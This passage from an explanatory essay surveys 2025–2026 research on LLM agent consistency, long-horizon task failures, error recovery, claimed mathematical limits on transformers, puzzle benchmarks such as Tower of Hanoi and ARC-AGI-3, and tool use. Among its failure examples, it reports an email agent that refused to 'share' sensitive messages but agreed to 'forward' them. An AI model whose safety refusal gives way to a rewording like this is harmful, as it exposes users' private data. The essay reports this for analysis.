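A larger experiment by Mehta, in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compares tasks instead of models. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, for 8,000 runs in total. The questions required looking up and combining information. Models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different routes across the ten runs, compared with 41% to 65% where they took four or more. A gap remained after controlling for difficulty. Variation is therefore a useful warning that an agent may be wrong, whether or not it causes the error.

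Some variation between runs is harmless. In 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents usually picked the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently. Of the two, only variation in the choice of tools was associated with failure.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured how much of a model's error is random. They took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, and divided the errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between samples.

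The calculation is simplest for the paper's software tasks. If a model's code passes a given test with probability *q*, its average squared error on that test is 1 − q. This error is the sum of a bias term, (1 − q)², and a variance term, q(1 − q). A test that the code always fails adds only bias. The paper defines error-incoherence as the total variance across all tests divided by the total error. It ranges from 0 (all errors are systematic) to 1 (all are random).

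Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer runs might come from harder tasks, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same task that were above and below its median number of actions. The two groups had similar scores, but errors in the longer runs were more random. This doesn't show that length causes randomness, because an agent that has already gone wrong may take more actions as a result.

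Larger models did not clearly reduce inconsistency. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions but tended to become more random on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Combining several answers reduced the random share of error, but this is much less practical for an agent's actions, such as deleting a file, than for exam questions.

These results are compatible with the finding that the runs within most sets of repeated runs in METR's data all have the same outcome, because the random share of the error can rise with task length and still be small. For GPT-5's tasks near its horizon, again assuming that the third with mixed outcomes succeed half the time, variance accounts for 0.25 out of a total squared error of 1.5, or about 17%.

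### What goes wrong during long tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened some tasks by adding necessary steps and created others by joining several short tasks. Versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 attempted more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, producing over 3,100 records of agents at work.

Success usually held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. For example, the paper describes a robot agent that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely when a task requires three steps in sequence. If it succeeded at each step 95% of the time, it would complete all three 86% of the time. Its complete failure means that combining the steps made them harder or required something new, such as working out their order.

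A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. Of the failures, 72.5% happened while the agent carried out the task, for example when it misread an instruction, planned badly, missed a change in its surroundings or built on an earlier mistake. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, false assumptions or ignoring a constraint that was still in the context.

These percentages are rough. The model's labels agreed well with a person's, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But that check covered only 40 failures, and two human experts scored only 0.61 against each other. A failure could also belong to several types.

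Some of the failures are clear cases of inconsistent reasoning. A shopping agent filtered for new items, then added a "renewed" item to the cart after a lot of browsing, although its instructions were still in the context. Wang and colleagues also describe an email agent that refused to "share" sensitive messages but agreed to "forward" them. Other failures have more to do with planning, as when a database agent deleted the backup before it finished transferring the data.

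The seven types don't separate consistency from agency. An agent that gets a "permission denied" message and carries on as if its command had worked has failed both to connect two facts and to notice an error. Ignored constraints, the most obvious contradictions, are only part of the 27.5%, so they seem to be a minority of failures.

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in total. On software tasks, the average score, which included partial credit, fell from 0.90 for tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for those that take two hours or more. On document processing tasks, it hardly changed, falling from 0.74 to 0.71.

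If longer tasks were harder mainly because they gave an agent more chances to make a mistake, both scores should have fallen. One possible explanation is that the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably predict how many steps an agent needs. A person might spend two hours merging spreadsheets that an agent can merge with one short program. Software tasks of that length more often involve several parts that have to work together.

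In the same study, Khanal and colleagues looked for meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. The strongest models melted down most often, in up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to these models' more ambitious plans. Their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses over about five calls, so it could miss an agent that keeps repeating the same failed command.

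A scaffold with added memory either lowered scores on long tasks or made no difference for each of the ten models. This is evidence that simple notes won't stop agents from losing track, though better-designed ones might.

### Catching errors in time

The simple model treats every mistake as fatal, but an agent can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its 50% horizon then rises from 69 steps to 693, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

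Checking can also do harm. If the same agent wrongly changes 1% of the steps it got right, lasting errors rise to about 1.1% of steps and its horizon falls to 63 steps, shorter than with no checking. To benefit from checking, an agent has to be good at telling correct work from incorrect work.

Progress on that skill has been uneven. According to an agent reliability tracker from Princeton, recent frontier models' stated confidence has come closer to their actual accuracy, but the models have not become better at telling which tasks they will get right. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. A failed software test provides such evidence, but an agent writing a strategy report rarely gets any before the report is finished.

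Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by replacing a model's earlier running totals with a history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The largest models stayed almost perfect when given a correct history of the same length, so for them the mistakes, not the length, caused the drop in accuracy. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

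Models trained to reason in writing did not have this weakness. The accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so the models may have avoided the problem by ignoring them. An agent on a real project can't always ignore its earlier work, because it has to extend code it has already written.

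Sinha and colleagues also found that past errors led to new ones in more realistic tests of agents, including web shopping. Wang and colleagues add that a bad early plan affects every later step and becomes hard to undo. Noticing an error doesn't help if the damage is permanent, as it is when the only backup is gone.

People may be better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The half-life model predicts that they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also pointed out that mixing testers of different skill would produce the same pattern, since the more skilled ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

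An agent often notices an error because a result conflicts with something else it knows. For example, an invoice total doesn't match the order, or a file the agent thinks it has changed still has yesterday's date. Consistent reasoning would therefore help agents finish longer tasks even if it didn't reduce their initial mistakes, because they would catch more of them in time. It would not be enough on its own, because an agent that sees that the totals don't match still has to find out why, decide whether the difference matters and get back to the original job.

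## Whether the remaining gaps need a new method

Developers have improved consistency and agency by training the same general kind of network in new ways and building better software around it. Some researchers think this approach can't close the remaining gaps, because they attribute the failures to how language models are built.

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. As a transformer processes each piece of text, it uses a mechanism called attention to give some earlier pieces more weight than others. Critics blame the remaining gaps on this design, on the training goal of predicting the next piece of text, or on both. Text that sounds right is often a good prediction even when it doesn't follow logically from what came before, so training on prediction does little to teach a model the difference.

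### A limit on every program

Some critics offer mathematical proofs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents several arguments that language models must make mistakes. One builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

To see why, suppose someone had such a predictor. They could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The program runs forever if the predictor outputs "stop" and stops if it outputs "run forever", so the predictor is wrong either way.

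Mohsin and colleagues show that a model answering such questions must be wrong infinitely often. Suppose it were wrong about only a thousand programs. A programmer could add a list of the thousand correct answers, and the model and list together would always be right, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument works for any finite number of errors.

The proof assumes that the model is an ordinary computation, that it always answers yes or no, and that the supply of questions is unlimited. A model could avoid the errors by answering "I don't know" to some questions. Mohsin and colleagues point out that checking whether a set of axioms leads to a contradiction is a problem of the same kind. No system can therefore judge consistency correctly in every case.

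But the proof would apply equally to any program that replaced the transformer, and to people too if a computer could in principle simulate human thought, so it can't be a reason to prefer a new method. It also doesn't establish how often the errors would matter, since they might all concern programs that nobody would write.

Another of their arguments does concern training. A model that has learned only from text written by people has never practised continuing from its own mistakes, so one mistake makes the next more likely. That is a fair description of early language models, but reinforcement learning changes this because the model practises on its own attempts, including the bad ones.

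### Proposed causes of reasoning failures

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, collected published failures and the explanations researchers have suggested for them.

| Failure | Suggested cause |
|---|---|
| Keeping to a familiar pattern after the rules change | Training to predict text rewards completing patterns |
| Losing track of information in a complex task | Attention spreads over too many things |
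| Giving different answers when facts come in a different order | Each piece of text can draw only on earlier pieces |
| Miscounting letters | The model receives text in chunks |
| Misjudging how objects behave | The model has read about objects but never handled them |

Much of the evidence comes from models such as GPT-4, o1 and o3-mini, which are several generations old. The causes also differ in how fundamental they are. For example, Song and colleagues report that the reversal curse, the failure to reverse a learned fact, did not affect BERT, a transformer trained to fill gaps in text. The failure therefore comes from the training rather than the transformer itself.

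In Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind*, Peiyang Song said that scaling alone was unlikely to remove every failure. He thought human-level reasoning might need new architectures, better internal models of the world, training to handle changes in wording, and closer links to structured reasoning and physical interaction. Of these, only new architectures would necessarily replace the transformer. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who did not co-write the survey, went further, calling written reasoning "still just next-token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought" and saying researchers had basically found the limits of transformers.

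### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried to find the point at which written reasoning stops helping. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

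Shojaee and colleagues found that on the easiest puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they were well below their output limit. Giving models the method for solving Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude could nearly always solve Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The researchers suspect that the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing.

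Gary Marcus thought the results strengthened his long-standing criticism. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argued that even the newest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond the kinds of cases in their training data.

Several critics replied that the test was unfair. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculated that writing out the moves for 13 disks would take more than the 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) that the models could produce. They added that a model that gets 99.99% of moves right has only a 44% chance of getting all 8,191 moves right.

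Neither point explains the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40, long before the models reached their token limit. Claude's error rate per move must also have risen with the size of the puzzle. If it solved 95% of five-disk puzzles and made errors at the same rate per move on longer ones, it would solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, but almost none of the solutions it tried in its reasoning for eight or more disks were right.

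The critics were right about some of the River Crossing puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that Apple had marked models as failing puzzles that had no solution. The revised paper drops the versions with six or more pairs, but the models had already failed with three pairs.

The main dispute was over tools. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models wrote a program to print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They compared listing the moves to integrating by hand in a maths exam, which a teacher requires to find out what students understand.

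Khan and colleagues' own experiment is harder to explain as recall. Without tools, the reasoning model o4-mini sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it tackled a version with 20 pairs and a four-person boat. Its first method failed in a simulation it ran, so it switched to one that worked. GPT-4o had the same tools and also started with a flawed method, but it gave an invalid answer because it didn't detect its mistake. These results come from only a handful of conversations.

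Five months after Apple's paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. For each move, the system queries a language model several times and chooses an answer by vote. If each call is wrong 1% of the time, independently, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and more votes reduce the risk further. So a system can complete a long task without errors even if the model it uses sometimes makes mistakes. However, people had divided this task into single moves, and many jobs are harder to divide into such simple steps.

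### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a system can organise its own work. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. An agent has to work out what its actions do, how the game works and what the goal is, then plan how to reach the goal and change the plan when something unexpected happens. Every game has been solved by people with no special training, though not by everyone who tried it.

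According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the best frontier model in March scored 0.37%. The scoring makes such results look worse than they are, because for each level it squares the ratio of the actions a good human player needs to the actions the AI needs. An AI that finishes a level in 100 actions when the human needs 10 scores 1% for it.

Later models still failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game based on mirror images. GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but never acted on it, and instead kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a wrong theory.

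Scores then rose quickly, as the table shows. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises older material when the record gets too long.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.26% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
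| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports a higher score for Claude Fable 5.2, 79% on the standard setup.

Whether the adapted score is fair depends on who made the adaptations and what they changed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. An earlier test shows why he excludes such software. With a scaffold handmade for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's settings contain no such knowledge of the games. They mainly keep the model from losing track of its earlier reasoning,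 so the 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra is mostly a memory problem.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup the model also needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. The result is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat memorised solutions.

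ARC Prize doesn't consider this proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In his review of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, Mowshowitz found the model extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted. A game's goal stays the same while the agent looks for it, but a user's wishes can be vague, unstated or partly undecided.

### Whose consistency a proof checker provides

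Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, first as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a small computer program can check that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

No known reasoner could write such a long proof unaided without making a mistake. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of a hidden mistake, the whole proof would be free of mistakes about once in 24 million attempts. Much of the length was unnecessary, though. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length.

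One could argue that Lean, rather than Claude, made the final text consistent. Claude may have written many faulty steps that Lean rejected, leaving only the steps that passed. If a model needs an outside program to detect conflicts between its statements, it still has the consistency gap.

But Lean can't supply the ideas. A program that typed random symbols into Lean would never prove anything interesting. Claude and Alpöge found the proof, and Lean verified that it was logically valid. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend by the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to do that themselves.

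In mathematics, it hardly matters whether consistency comes from the system itself or from an external checker, because a checker is always available. It does matter in work such as legal advice or choosing a research direction, where no program can certify the steps and the system can rely only on its own ability to detect inconsistencies.

### How much of the progress comes from tools

Marcus applied a similar argument to AI progress in general. Writing in May 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, he thought much of the recent improvement probably came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, rather than from larger models. He thought this vindicated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He expected this approach to work best in coding and mathematics, where formal checking is possible.

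The usual reply is that people rely on tools too. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet still understands accounting, and engineers aren't judged by their long division. Apple's comparison to an exam makes sense for a teacher who wants to know what a student understands, but an employer would let the same student use software. Most definitions of AGI are closer to the employer's view because they concern what a system can do.

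The reply is more convincing when a system chooses or makes its own tools. In a separate test where GPT-6 Astra could run code, it built new tools for each ARC-AGI-3 game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and a consistency checker to compare its predictions with what happened. Even when it couldn't run code, the model invented a compact notation for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Marcus could fairly call this symbolic reasoning, but a neural network invented the symbols.

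A better test of his claim is whether models also improve without tools. *Think Fast* (2026) allows this test by having models answer immediately, without written reasoning. One of its tasks, Tower of London, is a smaller puzzle similar to Tower of Hanoi. The model must rearrange coloured balls on pegs in as few moves as possible, up to seven. Researchers later ran most of the same tests on GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of them.

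| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Tower of London | 37 | 70 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

The researchers estimated that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This growth was much faster than in earlier models, so the new time horizon exceeded forecasts that extended the earlier trend.

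The estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 tests, leaving too few hard tasks to find its limit. Fitting a curve to the real results gave an estimate of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten hypothetical tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. One critic saw no good reason to assume complete failure on tasks of two to four hours. The model's horizon also varied widely between tests, from about 15 seconds on KenKen to over two hours on a test of spotting sabotage.

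Still, the improvements in the table don't depend on the exact horizon, and tools can't explain them directly. They don't refute what Marcus said about the earlier model he was discussing. He could also reply that developers use automatic checkers during training and that the network has absorbed the results. That is probably true of competition mathematics, but a network that keeps the skill without the checker has learned it.

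The results also weaken Nanni's description of written reasoning as a trick. In one experiment, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points even though the numbers contain no reasoning. Extra text gives a transformer more computation steps, and the model seems to have used them to work on the problem internally.

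### What would count as a new method

The two sides often agree about what happened but disagree about what to call it. For Marcus, a language model with a code interpreter and a proof checker is a different kind of system from a language model alone, so every success with tools supports his view that language models needed something more. Khan and colleagues see the same tools as a way for an already capable model to act, so for them the same successes show that the model was not the bottleneck.

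Song's claim that scaling alone won't be enough is now a modest one, since no leading developer relies on scaling alone. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning was a new method compared with the training of GPT-4, and it came with large improvements on logic puzzles. If this counts, closing the gaps did require a new method, and part of that method arrived in 2024.

Nanni and Thane Ruthenis mean a more radical change, replacing the language model as the core of the system. The evidence for this has weakened. The proofs apply to all programs, not only language models, and many of the failures in the survey have become rarer with better training. Models now also win unfamiliar games of a kind they lost in March. It is hard to be more definite about transformers in particular because the leading companies publish little about how their newest models work, and some may already have changed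 the design.

Continual learning is the hardest case to classify. A system that kept changing its weights as it worked could still be a transformer, but it would differ from current products in the way that matters most to Dwarkesh Patel. Limited forms of continual learning already exist. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2's private test scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. He attributes this year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which usually means training a model further on the puzzle it is trying to solve. Those puzzles come with worked examples, so the system can immediately check whether its adjustment helped, which is rarely possible in a job.
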